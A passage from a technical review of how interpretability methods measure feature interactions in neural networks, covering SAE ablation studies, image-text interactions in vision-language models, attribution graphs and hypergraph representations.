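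The sign rule contradicts that conclusion, because an AND also gives subadditive ablations. But the results don't establish AND gates either, because the three features come from different layers and may form a chain. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), a companion paper, reports such chains in Geneformer. Removing a layer 0 feature for DNA damage weakened a similar feature at layer 5, and removing the layer 5 feature weakened a layer 17 feature for the transition to cell division. Removing the layer 0 feature also weakened the layer 17 feature, which Kendiukhov calls a skip connection. But that experiment didn't hold the layer 5 feature fixed, so the effect may have passed through it.

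The measure itself may also produce subadditivity. The triplet study expresses each effect as Cohen's $d$, a mean change divided by a standard deviation, and computes

$$R = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}$$

Values of $d$ don't generally add, even when the changes do. Suppose $d$ is the mean change divided by the standard deviation of the change across cells, and three features have equal effects that add exactly but vary independently from cell to cell. The joint mean change is then three times as large as for one feature, but its standard deviation is only $\sqrt{3}$ times as large, so $R$ is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58. For two features it is 0.71. The study's averages were 0.59 for three features from the same pathway and 0.74 for pairs. If the study used this form of $d$, features with no interaction could have produced nearly the same ratios.

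Opposite signs cause another problem. If one ablation raises a target by 1 and another lowers it by 0.5, additive effects give a joint change of 0.5, while the absolute values sum to 1.5. In the companion paper, about 80% of significant ablation effects lowered the downstream feature and 20% raised it, so such cancellation could occur. (Kendiukhov calls the 80% "inhibitory", although a fall after removal means that the source normally supports the target.)

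Reporting the raw changes in activation would avoid both problems.

### Language-specific features

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, reported the opposite pattern. For each language and layer, they ranked SAE features by how much more active each feature was on text in that language than on text in nine others. They then removed the top two features in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured the rise in cross-entropy loss, which is higher when a model gives the correct next token a lower probability.

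In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing both French features increased the loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint increase was about equal to the sum of the separate increases. Deng and colleagues conclude that the features of a language are synergistic.

This is the pattern of an OR gate under the sign rule. Losing one French feature does less damage while the other remains, much as the IOI backup heads limit the damage from removing the Name Movers. The evidence suggests that the features partly substitute for each other. "Synergy" accurately describes the ablations, but it implies that the features need each other. A chain can't explain the result, because both features are in the same layer.

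The loss function, however, might create an interaction even when the features' effects on the logits add exactly. Suppose the correct token leads its only rival by 3 logits, and each feature contributes 2 logits to that lead. Removing either feature raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.31, and removing both raises it to 1.31. The joint increase is 1.26, more than twice the 0.53 total of the two separate increases. The loss is much closer to linear over smaller changes, which would explain why the effects on Japanese were additive. In the layers with large effects on Spanish, one of the French features was also a top Spanish feature, so there may have been only one important effect to measure.

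The way Deng and colleagues removed the features could also matter. They used directional ablation, which deletes everything the activation contains along a feature's decoder vector $\hat d$:

$$x' = x - \hat d\,\hat d^{\top} x$$

If two decoder vectors aren't at right angles, removing one also changes how much there is to remove along the other. When two equally active features are at an obtuse angle, each single ablation removes less than that feature's own contribution, so the effect of ablating both can exceed the sum of the single effects even in a linear model. Repeating the experiment on logits and subtracting only each feature's own contribution would show how much of the result comes from substitution between the features.

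### From small groups to attribution graphs

These measurements cover very few of the combinations that matter for a graph. Ma and colleagues tested 120 pairs per prompt, but the 4,188 active occurrences in Llama-3.2-1B form about 8.8 million pairs. Even if only a small fraction of those pairs interact, they could affect many nodes.

The choice of features may matter even more. Ma and colleagues selected features by activation size, but this is a poor guide to importance. In the pruning experiments on IOI with Llama, the 100 features with the largest activations gave a KL divergence of 1.52, compared with 1.13 for the 100 with the highest gradient scores. Selecting by activation also leaves out inactive features. The additivity of the most active features therefore may not extend to the features that drive a behaviour.

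Removing features at only one token position also misses much of what attention does. Attention scores are bilinear, so if only one of two positions changes, the query-key interactions described earlier can't appear in the next layer's scores between them. Detecting these interactions requires removing features at both positions.

Finally, three of the four sets of experiments measured logits, accuracy or loss at the end of the model. The single-cell experiments measured internal features, but these were several layers away from the ablated ones, and everything in between could change in response to the ablation. None of the experiments isolates the interactions among one node's direct inputs, which a researcher would need to measure to decide whether the edges into that node can be considered separately.

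## Interactions between image and text features

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input. If the image shows a red cup on a blue plate, the model should answer "red" to "What colour is the cup?" and "blue" to "What colour is the plate?" The effect of the red part of the image depends on the question, and the effect of the word "cup" depends on the image, so the model has to compute interactions between image and text features.

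### Why a sum can't match images to captions

The simplest case is a task with two images and two captions, in which a model should score matching pairs higher than mismatched ones:

| | Image of a cat | Image of a dog |
|---|---|---|
| "A cat" | 1 | 0 |
| "A dog" | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the score is a sum $f_T(t) + f_V(v)$ of a text score and an image score. The two matching pairs then have the same total as the two mismatched pairs, $f_T(\text{cat}) + f_T(\text{dog}) + f_V(\text{cat}) + f_V(\text{dog})$. The matching pairs therefore can't both score higher than both mismatched pairs, however good the separate text and image networks are. The four-way difference is 2 in the table and 0 for any sum. In an image search, a sum would rank the images in the same order for every caption.

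Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, count how many tasks additive scores cannot fit. With one binary text feature and one binary image feature, there are 16 ways to label the four combinations. Additive scores can fit all of them except XOR and its opposite, the matching task. The 14 they can fit include AND, so an additive score with a cut-off can classify correctly even when the labels contain an interaction. For three text features and three image features, Hessel and Lee sampled over five million random logical functions, and additive scores couldn't fit any of them perfectly.

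### The additive-projection test

A model that can compute interactions may still not rely on them. To test this, Hessel and Lee run a trained model on every combination of $N$ texts and $N$ images, including mismatched ones. They then replace its score for each real pair with

$$\hat f(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k)$$

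They prove that this is the sum of a text score and an image score closest to $f$ in squared error over all $N^2$ combinations. In the matching table all three averages are ½, so the projected model gives every pair ½, which is no better than guessing. The projection removes $f - \hat f$, which is the four-way interaction between text and image, averaged over all the texts and images in the data as baselines.

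The loss in performance varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Full model | Projected model | Constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a dot product (synthetic) | 99.0 | 53.8 | about 50 |
| Questions about images, VQA 2.0 | 70.3 | 40.5 | 23.4 |
| Questions about images, GQA | 60.3 | 41.0 | 18.1 |
| Twitter sentiment | 80.9 | 80.7 | 66.2 |
| Role of the image in a Twitter post | 53.4 | 51.0 | 17.2 |

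The numbers are accuracies, except in the last row, which gives F1 scores. VQA 2.0 and GQA have questions balanced so that a model can't do well using the text or the image alone. The two Twitter tasks come from a group of seven social media tasks without such balancing. On six of the seven, the projection barely lowered performance.

On the sentiment task, a linear model reached 76.1% and a model that can multiply features reached 80.9%. The projected model, which removes interactions between image and text but keeps those within each modality, retained nearly all of this gain. The gain therefore probably came from combining text features with each other, or image features with each other. Comparing only the first two models can mislead readers into crediting interactions between image and text.

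Hessel and Lee caution that the test describes a particular model on a particular dataset, not what the task requires. A better model might find useful interactions that the tested models missed. The test also relies on mismatched image-text pairs, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

More recent studies of larger models use partial information decomposition instead. As *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) explains, this method divides the information that an image $X^v$ and a text $X^t$ carry about an answer $Y$ into redundant information $R$, unique information $U_v$ and $U_t$, and synergy $S$:

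$$I(X^v;Y) = R + U_v, \qquad I(X^t;Y) = R + U_t, \qquad I(X^v,X^t;Y) = R + U_v + U_t + S$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, not the interaction defined earlier. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) applied the method to 20 vision-language models on six benchmarks. Synergy was relatively high on some benchmarks, while on others the models relied more on information from the text alone. Although POPE and Reefknot both test for hallucination, POPE had high synergy and Reefknot had high unique text information. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) had already reported this contrast.

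These results match Hessel and Lee's finding that a model's dependence on both inputs varies by dataset, but the two methods measure different quantities. Let $Y$ be the sum of two independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. Each coin gives 0.5 bits of information about $Y$, and both together give 1.5 bits, so the synergy is at least 0.5 bits even though the four-way interaction is zero. High synergy therefore doesn't show that a model combines image and text non-additively.

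### Second-order attribution for dual encoders

CLIP and similar models are dual encoders, which score how well an image and a caption match. One network turns the image $a$ into a vector $g(a)$, another turns the caption $b$ into a vector $h(b)$, and the score is their dot product:

$$s = g(a)^{\top} h(b)$$

The score is bilinear in the two vectors, like an attention score. If both encoders map cats to $(1, 0)$ and dogs to $(0, 1)$, the dot products reproduce the matching table. The encoders don't exchange information before the dot product, so image and text interact only there. But each vector is a complicated function of its whole input, and the dot product alone doesn't show which words go with which parts of the image.

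Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, start from the four-way difference, with a black image $r_a$ and a row of padding tokens $r_b$ as the baselines. For a dual encoder it factors into

$$\big[g(a) - g(r_a)\big]^{\top}\big[h(b) - h(r_b)\big]$$

They then use integrated gradients to divide each bracket among the features of its own input. The attribution to image feature $i$ and text feature $j$ is

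$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i \Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\, J^b_{kj}\Big)(b - r_b)_j$$

where $J^a_{ki}$ is the derivative of the image vector's $k$th entry with respect to feature $i$, averaged along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and $J^b_{kj}$ is the same for the text. The attributions add up to the four-way difference, apart from the numerical error in the averages. Adding them within each image patch and each text token leaves one number for every patch-token pair.

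Integrated Hessians assign only half of a product $ab$ to the pair. This method assigns all of it when $a$ comes from the image and $b$ from the text, because it moves the two inputs from their baselines independently. However, it reports only pairs. If the text vector has a component that appears only when "red" and "cup" are both present, that component's interaction with the image is of order three or more, and the method divides it between the two words.

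Moeller and colleagues tested the attributions on captioned photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. For an OpenAI CLIP model on the COCO dataset, the patch with the highest attribution to an object's name was inside that object's box 79.0% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the best of the four other methods. The score also fell fastest with their method when they deleted patches in order of attribution. When they deleted and inserted words, a method that fits a simpler bilinear model did slightly better on one of the two CLIP models they compared.

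The attributions also suggest that CLIP penalises mismatches. In images with two objects, an object's name almost always had a positive attribution to its own box (97.1%) and usually a negative one to the other object's box (65.6%). But the sign depends partly on the baselines. If a mismatched pair scores 0 and every pair that includes a black image or padding scores 0.25, the interaction is $0 - 0.25 - 0.25 + 0.25 = -0.25$, even though the model gave the mismatch no negative score.

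Changing the caption is a more natural test. Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in each of 100 captions with a plausible but wrong one. The score fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the attribution to the original object's box. This supports the attributions, although the score would also fall if the wrong word contributed nothing. The method was least successful at locating objects in scenes such as bathrooms and baseball fields, where certain objects usually appear together. These scenes accounted for about half of the failures the researchers examined.

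### Weighted Banzhaf interactions

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, measure interactions by masking instead of gradients. They keep each patch and token with probability $p$, record the model's score $v(M)$ for the set $M$ that remains, and choose the constants that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{M}\Big[\Big(v(M) - e_0 - \sum_{i \in M} e_i - \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}\Big)^2\Big]$$

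With $p = 0.5$, this gives the Banzhaf interaction for each pair. Other values of $p$ give a weighted version, the quantity $J(p)$ from the section on indices. A higher $p$ keeps the masked inputs closer to natural ones.

Because the image and text encoders are separate, a thousand masked images and a thousand masked captions need only 2,000 encoder runs, and each of their million combinations can then be scored with a dot product. In practice this made the scoring more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about 5 times faster. The number of pairs of features is still a problem. An image with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens have 25,425 pairs, so for large inputs the researchers first select the most important patches and tokens, or keep only the pairs that join image and text.

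To check whether a method can tell objects apart, Baniecki and colleagues combined four images into one and named between one and four of the objects in the caption. A method scores well if it gives each name positive interactions with its own image and negative ones with the others. The maximum is 1, and random values score 0.25:

| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP, individual scores | 0.68 | 0.28 |
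| Shapley values, individual scores | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues, pairs | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Weighted Banzhaf with $p = 0.7$, pairs | 0.83 | 0.85 |

When the text names four objects, individual scores can show that all four images matter, but not which name belongs to which image. These scores rate each feature separately, so they are bound to fail the test, and the result is more a check on the methods than a discovery about CLIP. The test also counts negative interactions between a name and the wrong images as correct, although a model could recognise objects well without them.

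Which of the two pairwise methods does better depends on the task. The method of Moeller and colleagues did best at linking four names to four images, but it was much worse at finding the subsets of patches and tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Baniecki and colleagues attribute this to the method leaving out individual effects and interactions within the image or within the text. Pairwise values can also show that a model matched an image and a caption for the wrong reason. In one example, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" in the caption and a patch of the image showing the word "dollar".

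### Feature graphs of vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images usually mix the two inputs much earlier. In Gemma-3-4b-it, a vision encoder turns the image into 256 image tokens, and a language model processes them together with the text. When the model answers the question about the cup, attention heads at text positions can attend to the relevant image tokens, so the question helps determine which part of the image the model uses.

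*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* builds attribution graphs for this model with the attention patterns frozen, so the graphs leave out this selection. For the cup question, a graph could show "redness" features at some image positions feeding the answer "red". If a researcher used the same graph to predict the effect of changing "cup" to "plate", the prediction would be based on heads that still read from the cup. The word "cup" can have its own edges, but they represent only the content that the model copies from it, not its effect on where the heads attend in the image.

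The graph also excludes the vision encoder, because the transcoders cover only the language model's 34 layers. The graph starts from the image tokens, which already reflect any interactions among patches inside the encoder.

The paper's main patching example used the text "This is the planet" with pictures of Mars and Earth. When the researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, later features and the output changed to Earth. This is good evidence that the image features affect the answer. But the text was the same in both cases, so the experiment doesn't test how a question selects part of an image.

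The QK attributions described earlier could supply the missing information, with text features on the query side and image features on the key side, but the lists of feature pairs would be long. If 48 features are active at each position, as in these transcoders, each head has $48 \times 48 \times 256 = 589{,}824$ pairs between one text position and 256 image tokens.

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison in which the text does vary. Using the same Gemma model, the researchers traced words in image captions back to image patches, and removing the patches with the highest attribution made those words less likely. They then paired photographs with questions such as "What is the capital of France?". The graphs had few connections from the image to the answer, and removing the highest-ranked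 patches had almost no effect. The image's influence therefore depends on the text. This is an interaction, but seeing it requires comparing graphs for different prompts. The researchers also used five summary statistics of the graphs to predict which of 150 answers were hallucinated, and the predictions were only modestly better than chance (AUC 0.68).

Image generators have the same problem in the other direction, because image positions must attend to the right words. For "a red cube and a blue ball", the model must bring "red" to the positions where it is drawing the cube. *DifFRACT* studies the part of the generator FLUX.1[schnell] in which text and image have separate streams that exchange information through attention. It too freezes the attention weights, so its graph omits how text and image features jointly determine them. The prompt also affects the image stream through gates,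 which multiply each MLP's output by values computed from the denoising step and a summary of the prompt. The graph treats these gates as constants, so it omits this interaction between text and image as well.

The graphs are still useful for choosing which features to change. *DifFRACT* tested this on a colour prior, a tendency to give an object a particular colour. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone, and it destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active together. These interventions ran in the full generator, where attention can change in response, so their success doesn't show that the frozen edges account for the whole effect.

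Other graphs are pairwise by design. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) gives each pair of tokens in a vision-language model a single non-negative weight, then combines the weights along direct and indirect paths. Such a graph can rank words and image patches by importance, but it can't show that one token suppresses another or that a word matters only with a particular patch.

Evidence on how image features interact with each other is weaker. Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, scaled SAE features at the image positions of Qwen3-VL-8B. Doubling one set of features raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points, while changing that set together with a second one lowered it by about 1.7 points. Zhou concludes that the sets interfere with each other. But the joint intervention used a scale of 0.5 to match the overall size of the change, and in Zhou's formula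 this halves the features instead of amplifying them, so accuracy could fall even if the sets don't interact. A fairer test would double each set separately and then both together, and compare the changes in the logits.

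## Hyperedges and conditional edges as richer representations

The edge weights in a pairwise graph don't show that the red part of an image affects the answer only because the question is about the red cup. A hyperedge can show this dependence because it links a set of source nodes jointly to a target. Other notations keep ordinary edges but add nodes for products of features, or let one feature control the weight of another feature's edge (a conditional edge). Researchers have tried only a few of these notations on large networks.

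### What a directed hypergraph stands for

Enouen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Higher-Order Causal Structure Learning with Additive Models*, define a directed hypergraph as a set of nodes with hyperedges $(S, j)$, each of which runs from a set of parents $S$ to one child $j$. Every hyperedge has its own function, and the child's value is the sum of these functions plus independent noise:

$$X_j = \sum_{S} f_{S \to j}(X_S) + \varepsilon_j$$

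Suppose a child has three parents and two hyperedges, one from $\{1,2\}$ and one from $\{3\}$. The first two parents can interact, but the third only adds its own effect. The hypergraph gives more detail than an ordinary graph, which shows only three arrows, but less than the full structural equation, which also specifies the functions.

Dong, Mundo-Levano and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Directed Acyclic Hypergraph Learning*, use a narrower form with one number per hyperedge:

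$$X_i = \sum_{P} W_{i,P} \prod_{j \in P} X_j + Z_i$$

Here $P$ is a set of parents and $Z_i$ is noise. If each parent is either 0 or 1, the weights are the Möbius coefficients defined earlier. An AND has a single hyperedge $\{a,b\} \to t$ with weight 1. An OR equals $a + b - ab$, so it has two ordinary edges, each with weight 1, and a hyperedge with weight −1.

With continuous inputs, one number per hyperedge may not be enough to describe an interaction. The threshold unit $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ equals the product $ab$ when each input is 0 or 1, but at $a = b = 0.5$ the unit outputs 0 and the product is 0.25. Enouen and colleagues' form can represent both functions because the hyperedge keeps a function of the pair.

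### Learning hypergraphs from samples

Both papers try to find hyperedges from data about the variables, without knowing the equations. Enouen and colleagues prove that the data can reveal more than causal graph theorists usually assume. The standard tests check which variables are independent once others are known, and they often can't determine the direction of every arrow. If four variables are all connected to one another, for example, these tests can't distinguish between the 24 possible causal orderings. Enouen and colleagues add tests for joint dependence among three or more variables, which can rule out some of the orderings. They also prove that, for continuous variables with additive noise, the hyperedges can be identified from the data whenever the whole graph can.

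These theorems assume unlimited data. In practice, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables in the largest interaction. Enouen and colleagues tested this with 30 simulated variables, 10,000 samples and an average of four edges per node. Their method, HCAM, trains a neural network to predict each variable, uses the network to shortlist hyperedges, and then adds the ones that most improve the fit. The following table gives the number of errors in the recovered graph, compared with an older additive method, CAM, and with simply guessing that there are no edges:

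| Parents act | HCAM | CAM | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 67.7 | 42.7 | 128.7 |
| In pairs | 107.0 | 134.7 | 115.3 |
| In threes | 106.7 | 120.3 | 106.7 |

When parents acted in pairs, none of the six established methods beat the empty graph, which treats the variables as unrelated, but HCAM beat it modestly. When parents acted in threes, no method beat it.

Interpretability researchers have an easier problem in two respects. The order of a network's layers fixes the direction of the edges, and researchers can run the network on any combination of features instead of waiting for it to occur in the data. But the number of candidate hyperedges grows just as fast, and their graphs have far more than 30 nodes.

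Dong and colleagues address a different problem, fitting a hypergraph by gradient descent while keeping it free of cycles. They store the weights in an array and derive a smooth penalty that is zero only when there are no cycles. The faster version of this penalty works only if no weight is negative, and their learning method imposes that condition. The method therefore can't learn the OR above, or any relation in which one variable suppresses another. They also derive a penalty that allows negative weights, but it takes much more computation when hyperedges can have several parents.

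In their simulations, the penalties distinguished cyclic hypergraphs from acyclic ones. On measurements of signalling proteins in cells, the method matched 13 of 17 known edges and also found hyperedges, such as one from the proteins PKA and Mek to Raf. The hyperedges can't be checked against the reference graph, which contains only ordinary edges, but Dong and colleagues cite earlier biological studies that make these hyperedges plausible.

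### Synergy measured in bits

Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, define hyperedges by information instead of by the terms of an equation. They set the sources to independent, uniformly random values and measure how many bits of information the sources give about the target. This is the effective information, $EI$. The weight of a hyperedge from a set $A$ to a target $B$ is the information from all the sources together minus the sum of what each gives alone:

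$$w_{A \to B} = EI(A \to B) - \sum_{a \in A} EI(a \to B)$$

The random settings are interventions, so correlations in the original data don't affect the result. Yang and colleagues report a synergy of 0.189 bits for an AND and 1 bit for an XOR. Applying the same formula to an OR and a sum shows how much this quantity differs from the four-way interaction $I$:

| Target | Each source alone | Both sources | Synergy | Interaction $I$ |
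|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ AND $b$ | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.189 | 1 |
| $a$ OR $b$ | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.189 | −1 |
| $a + b$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $a$ XOR $b$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The measure can't distinguish AND from OR, and it gives a larger hyperedge to a plain sum, such as the earlier sum of two coin flips, than to either AND or OR. A hypergraph of a network built with this measure would therefore have hyperedges at nodes that only add their inputs.

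A second problem appears with larger sets. If the target is the XOR of $a$ and $b$, the set $\{a, b, c\}$ is also given a hyperedge of 1 bit, even though $c$ has no effect. The formula subtracts only the effects of single sources, so any set that contains a synergistic pair also gets the pair's weight.

Yang and colleagues tested the measure on small Boolean networks of up to eight nodes and on a machine-learning model that forecasts air quality. The forecasting model is closer to the problem of interpretability because the researchers can set its inputs freely. But its hyperedges describe how the model's inputs affect its predictions, and don't identify the internal features that combine those inputs.

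### Directed simplicial complexes of a small network

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) builds a higher-order structure from a neural network's neurons. Its basic unit is a directed simplex, an ordered list of neurons such as $(a, b, t)$. The last neuron is the target, and the others are predictors, which the method suppresses together. A directed simplicial complex must also contain every shorter list formed by leaving neurons out, so $(a,b,t)$ requires the edges $(a,b)$, $(a,t)$ and $(b,t)$.

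Setting neurons to zero can produce a combination of activations that no input would ever cause. Bleher avoids this by changing the input instead. If $J$ holds the derivatives of the $m$ active predictors with respect to the input $x$, the input moves in the direction

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\, J^{+}\mathbf{1}$$

where $J^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $J$ and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. This is the smallest change in the input that lowers all the active predictors at the same rate, if such a change exists. The network recomputes everything else along the way, so every intermediate state is attainable.

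The complex then grows one neuron at a time:

1. For every ordered pair of neurons, suppress the first on 128 inputs and test whether the second changes by more than a small margin. If it does, add an edge.
2. Extend each accepted list by another target, but only if all the shorter lists it requires are already in the complex.
3. Suppress all the predictors in the extended list together and test the new target in the same way.
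4. Label each accepted list with the fraction of the predictors' activation that had to be removed before the effect appeared and persisted. The label can't be lower than that of any shorter list it contains.
5. Stop when no further extension passes.

In a general hypergraph, each of $N$ neurons could be a source, a target or neither, which gives on the order of $3^N$ possible relations. With at most $k$ predictors and one target, there are on the order of $N^{k+1}$ candidates. For 1,000 neurons and two predictors, that is about a billion instead of about $10^{477}$. Most of this reduction comes from limiting $k$, because without a limit, eight neurons have 109,592 ordered lists of two or more, which is more than the $3^8 = 6{,}561$ assignments. The rule about shorter lists further reduces the number of tests. While varying the method's settings on two hand-built networks, Bleher never needed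 more than 104 tests for lists of any one length.

Those networks have eight and seven hidden neurons and classify points in a plane into four quadrants. In the network with eight, one first-layer neuron responds to points on the right, with activation $x$, and another responds to points in the upper half, with activation $y$. A later neuron combines them to detect the upper-right quadrant, which Bleher compares to an AND gate. The complex contains both edges into this later neuron but no three-neuron list that joins them. The two first-layer neurons don't affect each other, since moving a point left doesn't change its height. Because there is no edge between them, the method never tests them together.

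Testing them together wouldn't have revealed an interaction either. In the upper-right quadrant, the later neuron's activation is $x + y$. Removing the first input lowers it by $x$, removing the second lowers it by $y$, and removing both lowers it by $x + y$. The network excludes the other quadrants through negative weights from the neurons for "left" and "below", which are inactive here. The classifier as a whole therefore computes the conjunction, but it doesn't appear as an interaction between these two neurons on these inputs.

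The three-neuron lists that do appear may not be interactions. Bleher's test checks only whether suppressing the predictors together changes the target, and doesn't compare this with suppressing each one separately. In the network with seven hidden neurons, some second-layer neurons simply copy first-layer ones. Suppressing a neuron and its copy moves the input along the same path as suppressing either one, so the pair forms a simplex with any target that responds, which is the same problem that arises with components in series.

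Some edges in the complex point backwards through the network, because suppressing a later neuron by changing the input usually also lowers the activity of the earlier neurons that feed it. Only 40% of the edges in the eight-neuron network's complexes correspond to direct connections that circuit-discovery methods could find. On direct connections, the methods mostly matched the complexes, keeping all of the shared edges in 26 of 32 comparisons across both networks.

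Bleher then trained two networks of the same sizes, which classified over 99% of points correctly. Their complexes had up to 365 simplices, compared with at most 23 for the hand-built networks, and some lists contained five neurons. However, untrained networks with random weights gave complexes of similar size. For the larger architecture, five of the twelve untrained complexes were bigger than the trained network's complex for the same quadrant. Bleher concludes that a complex's size doesn't show that its structure was learned. The sizes are probably similar because every neuron depends on the same two input coordinates, so moving the input to suppress some neurons will usually change others, with or without training.

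### Products in an SAE's decoder

*PolySAE* works at a much larger scale, but it represents how features combine within one activation vector. It keeps the usual SAE encoder, which produces the list of feature activations $z$, and adds products to the decoder:

$$\hat{x} = b + Az + \lambda_2\, B(z \otimes z) + \lambda_3\, \Gamma(z \otimes z \otimes z)$$

Here $z \otimes z$ lists the product of every pair of activations, and the third-order term does the same for triples. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $\Gamma$ hold the directions that features, pairs and triples add, and the learned numbers $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ set the overall strength of the products. If both numbers are zero, the model is an ordinary SAE.

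The SAEs in these experiments have 16,384 features and therefore 134 million pairs. For GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, storing a direction for each pair would take about 100 billion numbers. PolySAE instead projects the features onto a small set of shared combinations $p = U^{\top}z$, and multiplies those:

$$B(z \otimes z) = C\,(p \odot p)$$

Sixty-four combinations were enough to capture most of the interaction structure, and using that many adds about 3% to GPT-2 small's parameter count.

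This saving limits which interactions the decoder can represent. As with bilinear layers, isolating the product $ab$ takes one combination for $a + b$ and another for $a - b$. Because the combinations must be at right angles, 64 of them can isolate at most 32 products. Yet 292,361 pairs among the 10,000 most active features had a non-negligible interaction strength. The directions for these pairs are therefore mixtures of the same 64 directions, so the model didn't learn them independently.

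Some of the pairs still have a clear meaning. Features for "surgery" and for transgender topics interact where the text refers to gender reassignment surgery, and features for "secret" and for WikiLeaks interact in the coined title "WikiSecrets". In a third-order example, features for the ending "-ing", the stock market and investment interact in the name "Investing.com". When a language model rated 70,000 pairs on how well their interaction matched a concept combining the two features, 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1.

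PolySAE's measured gains over ordinary SAEs were in classification. The comparison covered three types of SAE on four models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-2B. The test used a single feature to predict a label, such as a text's language or topic. F1 scores rose by an average of about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The improvement was largest for GPT-2 small (67.1 to 77.9 with TopK SAEs) and smallest for Gemma-2-2B with TopK SAEs (67.7 to 68.4).

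Reconstruction error, however, was higher with products in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in three and equal in two, though the differences were small. If the products described real structure that ordinary SAEs miss, we would expect lower error. The better classification might also come partly from the way PolySAE restricts its linear directions. The test of its design choices doesn't separate this effect from that of the products, because every version contained them.

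The steering experiment has a similar limitation. For 27 combined concepts, the researchers added the directions of two features to GPT-2 small's activations and checked whether the combined word became more likely. With features for Canada and oil, the model completed a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL". The target word rose in the ranking in 230 of 324 cases, and PolySAE's directions worked better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 concepts. But the steering vector was $d_i + d_j$, the sum of the two features' individual directions. The experiment therefore shows that PolySAE's linear directions are useful, but it doesn't test the product terms.

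Even a product term that fit perfectly wouldn't show that the network multiplies the two features. Suppose a layer computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ and writes the result in a new direction. If the features are always 0 or 1, this equals $ab$, so a product in the decoder fits both computations equally well. The new direction could also have come from another token position. The features and the product are all read from one vector at one layer, so there is no causal step between them. Testing for such a step would require changing the causes of "star" and "coffee" separately in an earlier layer, then measuring the "Starbucks" direction in all four combinations.

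### Keeping an ordinary graph

The simplest alternative to a hyperedge is an extra node. Attia and colleagues represent an interaction between exposures $E$ and $G$ by drawing arrows from both into a node $E \times G$, and another arrow from that node to the outcome. The corresponding regression is

$$g(\mathbb{E}[D]) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E + \beta_2 G + \beta_3\,(E \times G)$$

where $D$ is the outcome and the function $g$ sets the scale. The arrow from the product node means that $\beta_3$ isn't zero. In a "pure" interaction, $E$ and $G$ have no arrows of their own to the outcome. Their example is phenylketonuria, which causes intellectual disability only when a person lacks a particular enzyme and also has phenylalanine in their diet.

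One objection is that the two parents completely determine the product node, so nobody can change it separately. Attia and colleagues reply that each parent alone affects the node only probabilistically, which is true but doesn't make a separate intervention possible. In a neural network, a separate intervention may be possible. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for particular combinations of last digits, and researchers can suppress such a feature while leaving the features for the two digits in place. If a conjunction is spread over many neurons, as in the circuits described earlier, the product node is only a label until someone finds a direction that represents the conjunction.

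Another option is a conditional edge, whose weight is a function of other features. For $t = ab$, the edge from $a$ to $t$ has weight $b$. Clarice Weinberg proposed something similar for epidemiology, with arrows that point to other arrows. Attia and colleagues object that the usual rules for reading causal diagrams don't cover such arrows, and *A directed acyclic graph for interactions* makes the same objection. This matters less in a neural network, where researchers can write down the function and test it. They must still choose which feature is the source and which is the control. The choice is arbitrary for an AND, but in attention the value feature is the natural source and the query and key features are the controls. Head loadings and the edge labels in sparse mixtures of linear transforms are partial versions of this idea, since they identify what carries an edge but not what controls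 it, which takes a further step to explain.

Researchers can also draw a separate graph for each context, as they already do with attribution graphs when comparing the yellow and red banana prompts. But with $m$ features that can each be on or off, covering every context would take $2^m$ graphs. Comparing two prompts also doesn't show which feature changed the edges, since the prompts may differ in many features.

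*A directed acyclic graph for interactions* addresses that problem with an interaction diagram, which replaces the outcome with a node for an effect, such as the effect of treatment $A$ on outcome $Y$, written $\Delta Y_A$. An arrow from $Q$ to this node means that changing $Q$ changes the size of the effect. In one example, a genotype affects both hair colour and how much weight people lose after surgery. The surgery's effect then varies with hair colour, but dyeing someone's hair wouldn't change the effect, so the diagram has an arrow to the effect from the genotype but not from hair colour.

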